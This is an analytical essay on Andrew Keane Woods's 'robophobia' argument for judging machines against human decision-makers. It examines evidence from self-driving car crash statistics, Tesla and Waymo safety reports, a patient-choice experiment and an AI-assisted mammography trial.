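# Andrew Keane Woods's proposal to judge machines and humans by the same standard

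## What does Woods propose?

Andrew Keane Woods, an American law professor, uses the word "robophobia" for a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. These machines, such as self-driving cars and the software that gives a judge a risk score before a bail hearing, make decisions that a person would otherwise make. In *Robophobia*, an article in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, Woods (2022) argues that lawmakers tend to ask whether a machine has faults, when they should ask whether it does the job better than the person who does it now.

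Woods teaches at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles and was at the University of Arizona when his article *Robophobia* came out. Much of his other work is about who should govern the internet, and he is critical of the companies that build these machines. In *Who Decides What AI Decides*, a profile on the school's website, Krieger quotes him on "a kind of digital feudalism", in which a few firms set rules that he thinks belong to democratic politics. He calls himself a "techno-realist". One of the main exceptions in *Robophobia* reflects the same distrust of large firms, though the article can look like a defense of the industry.

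Woods complains that we "tolerate enormous risk from our fellow humans but almost none from machines". On 18 March 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator on board hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to federal crash investigators' *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The pedestrian died, and the governor suspended Uber's tests. That year, 1,010 people died on Arizona's roads, according to the state Department of Transportation's *Arizona sees fewer vehicle crashes, fewer people injured in 2018* (2019). Woods points out that the governor changed no policy in response to those deaths.

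This contrast compares death counts, but the two fleets drove very different distances. The Arizona Daily Independent's *Fewer crashes, fewer injuries, more fatalities on Arizona roads in 2018* gives 66,145 million vehicle miles for the state that year, or about one death for every 65 million miles. Uber's programme had covered only a few million miles in self-driving mode, according to Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018). At Arizona's rate, four million miles should produce about 0.06 deaths. One crash cannot establish a rate, but it is no evidence that the cars drove better than people. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, also reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than competitors' cars for over a year, while the company cut back some safety precautions. A governor who asked Woods's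 question in March 2018 could well have stopped the tests anyway.

### The argument

*Our Robophobia* (Woods, 2020), a Lawfare essay that previewed the article *Robophobia*, opens with parents who refuse the measles vaccine because it carries some risk. A small share of vaccinated children do develop flu-like symptoms, but these parents overlook the much greater risk of leaving a child unprotected against measles. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people reason about machines in the same way. They see that an algorithm will sometimes jail the wrong defendant, but do not ask how often judges do.

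Woods recommends judging a machine against the alternative to using it, usually the human it would replace, rather than against perfection. Aviation is probably his most instructive case. Pilots once warned that automated flight controls would bring new dangers, and Woods concedes that they were right. Crews grow complacent and understand their aircraft less well than earlier crews did, which may have caused some of the largest recent crashes. Yet flying is far safer than it was, so the new dangers did not settle whether to automate. Woods applies the same comparison to procedure. He welcomes demands for explanations of algorithms' decisions, but he notes that judges issue orders and lenders turn people down without giving reasons.

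This framing has since become familiar. In *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Defant (2026) writes that "the human driver is the control group" and compares robotaxi mishaps with the 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024.

Woods proposes that policy should assign a task to whichever performs it better, human or machine. He writes that we should "embrace robot decision-makers whenever they are better than human decision-makers". In the same passage, he rejects the idea that people have a right to a human decision regardless of how well humans decide.

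Woods accepts the common reply that preferring a human is a person's own business, but only when the choice harms nobody else, and he argues that few choices are like that. He invents a man named Alfred, who likes the warmth of human doctors and pays extra for them, though he knows they have lower success rates. Alfred takes his child to one as well. He drives himself to work because he distrusts self-driving cars and overrates his own driving. At the bank where he manages a loan portfolio, he follows his intuition and ignores the bank's algorithm. His choices raise costs for the other members of his insurance pool and put at risk his child, the people he drives past and everyone with a stake in the bank.

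Courts are a harder case for Woods because a litigant's choice of lawyer also affects other people. The law professor Eugene Volokh had proposed letting each litigant choose between human and AI representation. Woods asks why everyone else should pay for judges to sit through slower and less fair proceedings because one party prefers human lawyers.

The distinction between personal and public choices is sound, but the article applies it inconsistently. Woods says that a patient who picks a less effective human surgeon bears the consequences of that choice, and that society can allow it. Yet he lists Alfred's fellow policyholders among the people harmed by much the same preference. His conclusion even suggests possibly removing the choice where people pick worse human doctors over better machines. Woods probably sees a difference of degree. A patient with an expensive preference does limited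 harm to others, far less than a state that bars safer cars from the road.

Woods would also consider how fast a machine is improving, as well as how good it is today. He argues that machines as a class are improving much faster than people, and that an engineer can modify a disappointing robot judge in a way that nobody can modify a human one. He would therefore allow some machines that are still worse than humans, given "a high level of confidence that they will soon become better". His example is a car that is 20 percent worse than human drivers but would quickly become several times better with wide use. The Lawfare essay cites a RAND Corporation study on the lives that could be lost by waiting for near-perfect cars. A machine that should overtake humans within a year deserves more tolerance for its mistakes than one that may need decades.

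The proposal works only if someone first defines "better". A self-driving car that never went above five miles an hour might be very safe, but nobody would use it. Even safety is ambiguous, because a designer can minimise either total deaths or passenger deaths. People tend to want other people's cars to minimise total deaths and their own to protect the passengers. Bail decisions also have several aims, including predicting who will reoffend, avoiding discrimination and deciding quickly.

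Woods relies on a result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who showed that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. He paraphrases it loosely. Two of the three definitions he lists are equivalent, since flagging Black and white defendants as flight risks at the same rate means clearing them at the same rate. The theorem itself concerns whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group, and whether people with the same outcome get similar scores on average in each group. Except in special cases, no tool can satisfy all of these conditions. The result does support Woods's larger point that software forces a choice among aims that a judge can leave unstated. He concludes that officials who will not state their goal, perhaps because they do not know it, should not use an algorithm.

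### Where the standard is not equal

Woods allows some departures from a single standard for machines and humans. His allowance for improvement holds some machines to a lower standard than the people they replace. In the same passage, he says that a higher standard can make sense, particularly when little is known about how an algorithm performs. Each adjustment is reasonable on its own, but a new machine is often both improving and poorly measured, so one adjustment would lower the standard while the other would raise it. Woods does not say which should take priority. He asks only for a high level of confidence in the improvement, which is hard to have without measurements.

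The lower bar is perhaps less of a departure than it looks, since learner drivers and junior doctors already get something like it. Everyone expects them to improve, and they cannot do so without practice. Algorithms differ in scale, and Woods acknowledges that one bad algorithm, repeated over millions of decisions, will do more damage than one bad human.

Woods is equally opposed to favouring machines. People sometimes follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's, and they can trust a result too much merely because a machine produced it, which researchers call automation bias. "Pro-robot bias is no better than antirobot bias," Woods writes, and he accepts that being wary of machines makes sense where people are known to over-rely on them.

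Woods would also let policymakers refuse a machine that performs better overall if either of two conditions holds. One is that its harms are unequally distributed. If self-driving cars reduced total deaths but increased them for one part of the population, Woods thinks a government might reasonably decide that this inequality cancels the benefit, especially if the people harmed belong to a group that has fared badly before. He cites the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in Black men, as a reason for some patients to distrust the next medical experiment.

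The other ground is the power a machine gives its owner. Woods imagines a Facebook algorithm that really does widen the range of opinions users see. He says users could still sensibly refuse it if relying on it made them more dependent on a company that had already abused their trust. Even if the benefit were shared equally, the owner could still end up with too much power and too little accountability.

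Of these two exceptions, the unequal distribution of harm fits the comparative test better, because human decisions also distribute harm unequally. Woods wants biased judges and biased software compared in this way. The worry about ownership has no human counterpart in most of his examples. When a human judge rules on bail, for instance, no vendor's market position grows. This worry is a reason to refuse a machine however well it performs, and Woods doesn't say how large a gain in performance would outweigh it. He does say that none of the good reasons for wariness justifies the general hostility to machines that he sees in society.

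### The remedies

In the last part of the article, Woods offers what he calls "tentative policy prescriptions". He treats robophobia as an error of judgment and proposes to correct it with the usual tools for such errors.

The boldest of the borrowed tools is to switch the default. Woods says that a human now holds a job unless somebody makes the case for a machine, and he would reverse this. A motor vehicle department could issue driver's licences to robots automatically and make human drivers apply for a non-standard one. Health insurers could offer robotic care wherever it exists unless there was a compelling medical reason for a human, and courts could use algorithms for bail unless there was a compelling due process argument against them. His model is organ donation, where far more people donate under an opt-out system than an opt-in one.

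Switching the default to favour machines may not fit the comparative test. Woods does not use the phrase "neutral principle", but comparing performance seems to have little point unless the comparison starts out favouring neither side. He defends the switch by arguing that the existing default already tilts the debate. He also argues that it would put people's dislike of machines to good use, because anyone who objected would have to come forward and show that humans are "more effective, fairer, or safer".

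That argument is a fair way to challenge the current debate but a weaker way to decide cases. Where nobody has good evidence, the side without the burden of proof wins, so a machine default would assign unmeasured tasks to machines. Those are the cases in which Woods thought a higher standard might be right. The word "compelling" is also a problem, because the best-decider rule would let a slightly better human keep the job, while under two of his three illustrations slightly better might not be enough. Placing the burden on whoever holds the performance data, which will often be the machine's maker, would fit better with the rest of the article.

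Design is a gentler tool. People accept a machine's recommendations more readily if it has human traits or leaves them some control, and Woods mentions a proposal that algorithms pause before answering, as if thinking. He hopes that people will also see a humanlike machine as fallible and so not trust it blindly, but he warns that a machine that looks almost human can repel people. The obvious weakness is that pausing also makes people more likely to accept a bad algorithm's recommendations.

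Woods's proposals for education come closer to the comparative test itself. He suggests that a news report on a crash involving a self-driving car should give the number of crashes that human drivers caused over the same period, and that a report on a death involving new medical technology should give the ordinary death rate. This is largely reasonable, as long as reports on cars also give crash rates rather than only the number of crashes. He also cites Shelly, a tortoise-shaped robot from South Korea that withdraws into its shell when a child hits it. Its designers halved the abuse this way, but teaching children not to hit a robot is different from teaching voters to compare risks.

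The last remedy, which Woods calls the most radical in his Lawfare essay, is to remove humans from some decisions. Many laws and ethical codes require a human in the loop, a person who must approve or supervise a machine's decision or be able to override it. Woods thinks that the combination can be worse than either party alone, and he ranks the options "robot only > human only > human and robot". In the essay he calls this ranking the most rational preference "in many instances", but in the article he says more cautiously that there are scenarios in which it might hold. If the danger lies in mixing the two, Woods notes that a legislature could ban the human, or it could ban the semi-automated system and keep the human.

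### An experiment on patients

Woods later helped test whether information and framing change what people choose, in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, 2023). The team first interviewed 24 patients in Tucson. Most preferred an oncologist to an AI laboratory, even after hearing that the laboratory was more accurate. The team then ran a preregistered survey experiment in January and February 2021, with a final sample of 2,675 American adults that deliberately over-represented minority groups.

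Each respondent imagined being a patient with possible leukaemia or sleep apnoea. The family doctor offered a choice between Dr. Williams, a human specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where an AI system does the analysis. Insurance would cover only one, and either would cost the patient the same. The researchers randomly varied eight features of the story, including whether the doctor said studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists.

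After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the human and 47.1% the AI clinic. Three of the eight features made a statistically significant difference:

| What the story added | Odds ratio for choosing the AI clinic (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| AI proven more accurate than specialists | 1.48 (1.24–1.77) |
| A trained counsellor at the AI clinic listens to the patient | 1.27 (1.07–1.52) |
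| Doctor nudges the patient towards the AI clinic | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) |

An odds ratio of 1.48 means the odds of choosing the AI clinic were 48% higher with the information than without it. Because opinion was split nearly in half, that is a shift of about ten percentage points. The nudge produced a shift of between five and six points. The severity of the disease made no significant difference. Neither did assurances that the AI was free of racial or financial bias, or that it would tailor its advice to the patient.

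These results moderately support Woods's remedies. Telling people how the machine compares had a larger effect than anything else the researchers tried, which supports education, although a great many respondents still chose the human. The nudge is a less clear test of switching the default, because it combined a trusted person's advice with an easier option. The doctor said that she had been recommending the AI clinic to all her patients and that the nurse had already confirmed available appointments. The researchers also varied the features independently, so about half of the people who got the nudge heard nothing about accuracy. On average, then, the nudge moved people towards the AI whether or not they had any reason to think it better, and Woods's argument requires a method that distinguishes those cases.

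These results come from imaginary illnesses and an AI that the researchers stipulated was superior. Robertson and colleagues suspect that real patients would rely on their doctors even more. They were most surprised that participants were no more likely to choose the AI when the family doctor promised to explain the findings and work them into her own opinion. The wording may partly explain this, since the doctor made that promise about the results from either clinic and so gave nobody a particular reason to pick the AI.

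Other evidence suggests that patients do care who is in charge. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a 2025 survey of 13,806 people in 43 countries, 57.6% took a generally positive view of AI in health care. Yet 72.9% of those who answered the relevant question wanted physicians to lead the decision, even if that made it slightly less accurate. Many of these patients evidently like the technology but would still give up some accuracy to keep a doctor in control, so better publicity about the machines' performance may not change their minds.

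## Which human is the machine compared with, and how?

In the experiment that Woods helped run, some respondents heard that the AI was more accurate than specialists, but not which specialists, what sort of patients, what it was more accurate about, or how many cases the claim was based on. A hypothetical scenario can leave those details out, but before "better than a human" means much, a regulator has to decide which human to use (the average driver, say, or a sober and careful one), what conditions to compare the two under, which outcome to count and how much evidence to require. Driving has some of the best data, and Woods makes the comparison there himself.

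### Tesla's 2018 figures

Woods's example is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. He cites Tesla's safety report for the third quarter of 2018, in which the company reported one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles for American cars in general. The ratio is about 6.8, which Woods rounds to seven times fewer crashes.

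Most of the flaws in this comparison favour Tesla. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile. Teslas were fairly new, while the national figure includes old cars. Tesla counted only crashes hard enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint, but police records include many less severe ones. A person also supervised the car throughout, so Tesla's figure measures a human and a machine together, the combination Woods ranks last.

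One flaw instead favors human drivers. The national figure appears to divide the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles, but the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, as the robotaxi company Waymo points out on its safety page. An individual car was therefore in a crash about every 273,000 miles.

Woods concedes part of this in footnote 63. He writes that the "truest comparison" would be with a new car of similar value and performance, but that he did not have those statistics. Similar statistics existed. For the same quarter, Tesla reported 29.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. The rate was 52.1, about 1.7 times as high, when people drove its cars without Autopilot but with features such as automatic emergency braking.

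Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, then adjusted for road type in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). He used a study of Boston-area drivers in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of miles without Autopilot. A larger national study showed that drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it. If c is Autopilot's freeway crash rate and its overall rate is 29.9 crashes per 100 million miles, then 0.93c + 0.07 × 2.01c = 29.9, so c is about 28 and the rate on other roads is about 56. Weighting these rates by the national study's mileage (28% freeway, 72% other roads) gives about 48 crashes per 100 million miles. The same adjustment raises the rate without Autopilot only slightly, from 52.1 to 52.8.

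Autopilot's average advantage over eleven quarters fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters Autopilot did worse. Tesla owners were also concentrated in their fifties and sixties, and adjusting for age raised the crash rates by about 11%. The 10% is rough, since Goodall assumed that Teslas follow the national pattern and took the road mix from 25 Teslas and three other cars. Goodall could not compare Teslas with the general public because Tesla's definition of a crash was too vague, so there is no corrected version of Woods's 6.8.

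The baseline also changed in January 2023, when Tesla revised its past reports and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot (Goodall, 2024, *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*). The merged rate should have fallen between the two old rates, but it was higher than both in eight of eleven quarters. For early 2021, the old report gave 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles driven without Autopilot but with safety features on, and the new one gave 101.6 for all driving without Autopilot. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events that did not qualify. Goodall suspects that some crashes or miles went missing from the new category, though he could not establish why the numbers changed.

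### Waymo

The evidence on Waymo is much better. Its robotaxis have no human driver, although staff can advise a car remotely, and the company publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers.

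Deciding what counts as a crash was hard because federal rules made companies report almost any contact, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read accounts of 736 incidents from Waymo and other companies. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos, and counted all 159 as crashes.

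Over about 50 million miles, that makes 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for humans. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The cities differed a good deal:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
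| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means almost nothing because it rests on only two Waymo crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance. One fewer crash would have made Waymo 48% better than human drivers, and one more would have made it 55% worse. The institute's summary, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4% instead of 3%; the unrounded figure is 3.6%. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury-crash rate there 84% below that of human drivers.

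San Francisco deserves more attention because 25 crashes are enough to take seriously. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller gap may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Arizona police records also include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000, which makes Phoenix drivers look worse than San Francisco drivers. The human figure for San Francisco covers Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, and people probably crash more per mile on the dense city streets that Waymo uses.

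Waymo's own figures cover far more driving. Waymo (2026) announced in September that its cars had prevented an estimated 841 crashes with injuries, and its safety page gives the distance as 271.3 million miles up to June. The reduction is 82.12%, so human drivers would have had about 841 ÷ 0.8212 = 1,024 such crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 183. The 183 come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal government, but the 1,024 is an estimate, and the figure of 841 prevented crashes depends on it.

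To get that estimate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, again excluding freeways. It scales up the injury crashes, assuming people don't report 32% of them, and then weights the parts of each city where its cars drive most more heavily. The resulting human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the institute's 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap presumably comes from geography.

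Even so, the two sources agree closely on the percentage reduction in injury crashes. The institute found 81% fewer, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. The 82% figure is therefore more reliable than the count of 841 crashes avoided, since at the institute's rates Waymo would have avoided roughly 330 police-reportable injury crashes over the same 271 million miles.

Critics also point out that about half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, though arguably also a real benefit. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82% too. The airbag figure is a good answer because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

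Waymo's reply on traffic is weaker. If robotaxis put more cars on the road, they lose some of their benefit, and Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel it. The right figure depends on what the new trips replace. At 18% of the human rate, Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced and still reduce overall risk. But a trip the passenger would otherwise have taken by train replaces no human driving, so it adds risk.

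The driving conditions do not match perfectly either. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so Waymo's cars may simply have driven on slower streets. Neither source could adjust for time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow. Waymo's researchers have prepared for the move to faster roads by calculating separate human crash rates for freeways and for surface streets in several cities (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025).

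None of these objections seems large enough to account for a gap this large, but the results apply only to one company in a few places. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the institute's test. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from them because Cruise did not publish comparable mileage, and federal rules still do not require companies to publish it.

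### The average driver and the careful one

In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association responded to the institute's study by objecting, much as Woods does, that people expect self-driving cars to be "flawless" while accepting what human drivers do. Streetsblog USA complained instead that the standard set by human drivers is far too low.

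Both baselines for Waymo describe the average driver, including the drunk and the distracted. A car that only matched this average would be "somewhere between drunk and sober", as Goodall (2021) puts it in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. Using a study that had recorded more than 3,500 people in their own cars, he calculated that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver would crash 13.5 times per million miles, counting even bumps that did no damage. That is a third less than the rate for all driving, which was 20.2.

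Nearly all of the improvement came from paying attention. Removing only drunk driving lowered the rate from 20.2 to 20.1 crashes per million miles, probably because drunk driving makes up a small share of miles and most of these crashes were minor. Removing it would surely matter more for deaths. People with a child in the back seat had a rate of 6.7, half that of the careful driver.

If the same one-third reduction applied to the institute's data, careful humans would have about 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 1.28 would still be around 53% lower. This calculation is rough because the two studies define a crash differently. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it gives no real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

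Waymo offers a comparison closer to the one in Woods's footnote. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, it reports 90% fewer injury insurance claims than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars of all ages. Newer vehicles therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

Teoh and colleagues consider both the average and the careful driver legitimate baselines, and some laws already specify a careful driver. Woods's own test compares the machine with whoever would otherwise be driving. For a robotaxi, that is often a taxi or ride-hailing driver, for whom there is little public data, but late on a Saturday it may be a car owner who has been drinking. The average driver is a tolerable approximation of this mix. The careful driver is a better guide to the separate question of what people could reasonably demand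 of a machine.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

People care most about deaths, and deaths are rare. If a machine is exactly as deadly as human drivers, who have r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). We can be 95% confident that a machine is no worse than people if it drives far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%, which happens when rn is about 3. Goodall's 2021 paper gives an American rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles for 2018, so the machine would have to drive about 265 million miles without a death.

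Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this point in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. By their calculation, as Goodall reports it, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years. At 25 mph, that is 274 million miles, which was impractical for a test fleet at the time, though Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far.

But the calculation holds only if nobody dies, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. It combines them with serious injuries, and reports 55 fewer of these crashes than expected, a 95% reduction. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three observed, and as many as three may have been fatal. The national death rate is also a poor baseline for city streets. In the institute's data, human-driven vehicles were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

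At that rate, the institute's 50 million Waymo miles should have produced 1.1 fatal crashes. There were none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, about six would be expected. If at most one of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, its cars are very probably less deadly than people, since a fleet with the human rate would have so few less than 2% of the time. If all three were fatal, the evidence is weak, since such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

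Small improvements take far longer to detect. Showing that a fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers takes around 54 expected deaths, or nearly five billion miles at the national rate, because the difference has to stand out from random variation. A company would change its software many times over that distance, so the early miles would provide little evidence about the latest version.

Serious injuries are the best substitute for now, and three against 58 is a striking result. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, though Waymo was testing its own product.

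### A randomised trial

Medical researchers can make the conditions equal by assigning patients at random. The MASAI trial did this for breast screening in Sweden, with 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it cannot show how well the AI would do alone. Its results count against Woods's ranking of a human with a robot below a human alone, at least for this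 task.

The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. According to ecancer, 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 of 52,872 in the control group had one, or 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. So they showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

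Other outcomes look more favourable. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. An expert panel reports in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial also shows that such differences take a lot of evidence to establish. After the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 for those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The final figures were 6.4 and 5.0.

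The share of cancers caught needs careful interpretation, though. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would evidently not have been found before the next screening. They may be dangerous tumours that doctors caught early, or some may be tumours that would never have done harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That seems plausible, but interval cancers are the safer measure until doctors have followed these women for longer.

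A ride-hailing company could in principle run a similar trial by assigning trips at random to human drivers and driverless cars. This would settle arguments about whether the two groups drove on comparable streets and at comparable times of day, but the trial would still need an enormous number of trips to compare death rates.

### Averages that hide who is harmed

The institute's 68% figure combines very different results for different people. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate rests on three crashes. Its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far below the human rate or far above it. Waymo's longer record is reassuring. It includes nine injury crashes involving cyclists, while Waymo would expect 65 from human drivers.

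But a worse result for cyclists would hardly have shown in the total. If Waymo's cars had injured cyclists at twice the human rate, there would have been 130 such crashes instead of nine, and Waymo could still have announced a 70% reduction in injury crashes overall.

Koopman and Widen argue that a safe enough vehicle must do more than beat an average, and they also want regulators to examine risk in fine detail and consider who bears it. Woods accepts unequal harm as a reason to refuse a better machine, but a government can act on that only if it has figures for each group. Waymo publishes separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but its headline tables have no line for children. Federal investigators are looking into a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The smaller the group, the more miles of driving it takes to find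 out whether its members are safer.

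## How much better than a human must a machine be?

Waymo's robotaxis have around 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they would pass most of the proposed tests. The choice of a deployment threshold, the performance a machine must reach before anyone may use it, matters more for machines that are only slightly better or worse than people. Some researchers state their thresholds as percentages and others as multiples, so the table converts the main candidates into a common unit.

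| Threshold | Deaths for every 100 that human drivers would cause |
| --- | --- |
| 20% worse, but improving | 120 at first |
| Equal | 100 |
| 10% better | 90 |
| 75% better (four times as safe) | 25 |
| 90% better (ten times as safe) | 10 |
| 100 times as safe | 1 |

Woods would sometimes accept the first of these, but most of his evidence about the harm of waiting concerns cars that are already 10% better than human drivers.

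### The cost of waiting

That evidence comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. They compared a policy that lets consumers have self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model calculates road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars, based on assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, how much people drive, how safe ordinary cars become and whether owners can upgrade older self-driving cars.

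Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than people | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

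Early release saves 520,000 more lives than waiting in this pair. It also saves more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting never leads to fewer deaths, though the totals are sometimes similar.

Most of the lives saved in the early-release scenario must come from the later decades, when the cars are common and very safe. The study is therefore a better argument for starting early than for the figure of 10%. Its results also depend heavily on its inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model works out what follows from the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

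One of their premises is that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. That is plausible, but Waymo evidently did not need mass sales to reach its present record, at least on city streets it had mapped in advance. It reached that record over 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.

A threshold of 10% is also almost impossible to check before release. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take nearly five billion miles of driving, and by the same calculation a 10% reduction would take more than 21 billion. A regulator who asks for a car several times as safe as a human may just be allowing for measurement error, which is a better reason than robophobia.

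Kalra does not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average human driver. She thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between that and near perfection, because a public backlash after one crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. Woods leaves this out when he cites the study in his Lawfare essay. Koopman gives a real example in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International: Cruise had to shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though the company claimed, based on its data, a far better record than human drivers. RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time, and says he had no influence on the work.

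### A car that is worse today

Every policy that Kalra and Groves compared starts with a car that is better than the average driver, so their study does not directly support Woods's case for a car that is 20% worse. An example with invented figures shows what that case requires.

Suppose that human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and that self-driving cars start to do 10% of all driving, where people would have caused 4,000 deaths a year. For the first three years, the cars cause 20% more deaths than people would have, which is 800 extra deaths a year and 2,400 in total. The cars then improve and cause 80% fewer deaths than people would have, which saves 3,200 lives a year. At that rate, they offset the extra deaths in 2,400 ÷ 3,200 = 0.75 years, so the policy breaks even three years and nine months after release.

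| Years after release | If the cars improve after year three | If they never improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2,400 more deaths | 2,400 more deaths |
| 3.75 | Break-even | 3,000 more deaths |
| 5 | 4,000 fewer deaths | 4,000 more deaths |
| 10 | 20,000 fewer deaths | 8,000 more deaths |

There would be 1,000 extra deaths a year if Woods's phrase "80 percent as good" means the cars drive 80% as far per death.

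These figures seem to support Woods. Over ten years, the gamble saves lives on average if the chance of improvement is above 29%. If the government can withdraw the cars after three bad years, 11% is enough. Woods asks for "a high level of confidence", which is much stricter than either threshold.

But the arithmetic compares early release with never using the cars at all. A government could also keep them in a small test fleet until they are good enough. Compared with that option, early release justifies 2,400 deaths only if it brings the better car forward by more than nine months. If a fleet that did 1% of the driving would learn just as fast, the three years of learning would cause 240 deaths instead, and the other 2,160 would bring no benefit. Woods's case therefore depends on how much faster a large fleet learns than a small one, and he gives no evidence for this. Waymo's experience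 suggests that the difference may be modest. A licence that expires if the cars miss a deadline for improvement would fit Woods's argument, since he has less patience with machines that improve slowly.

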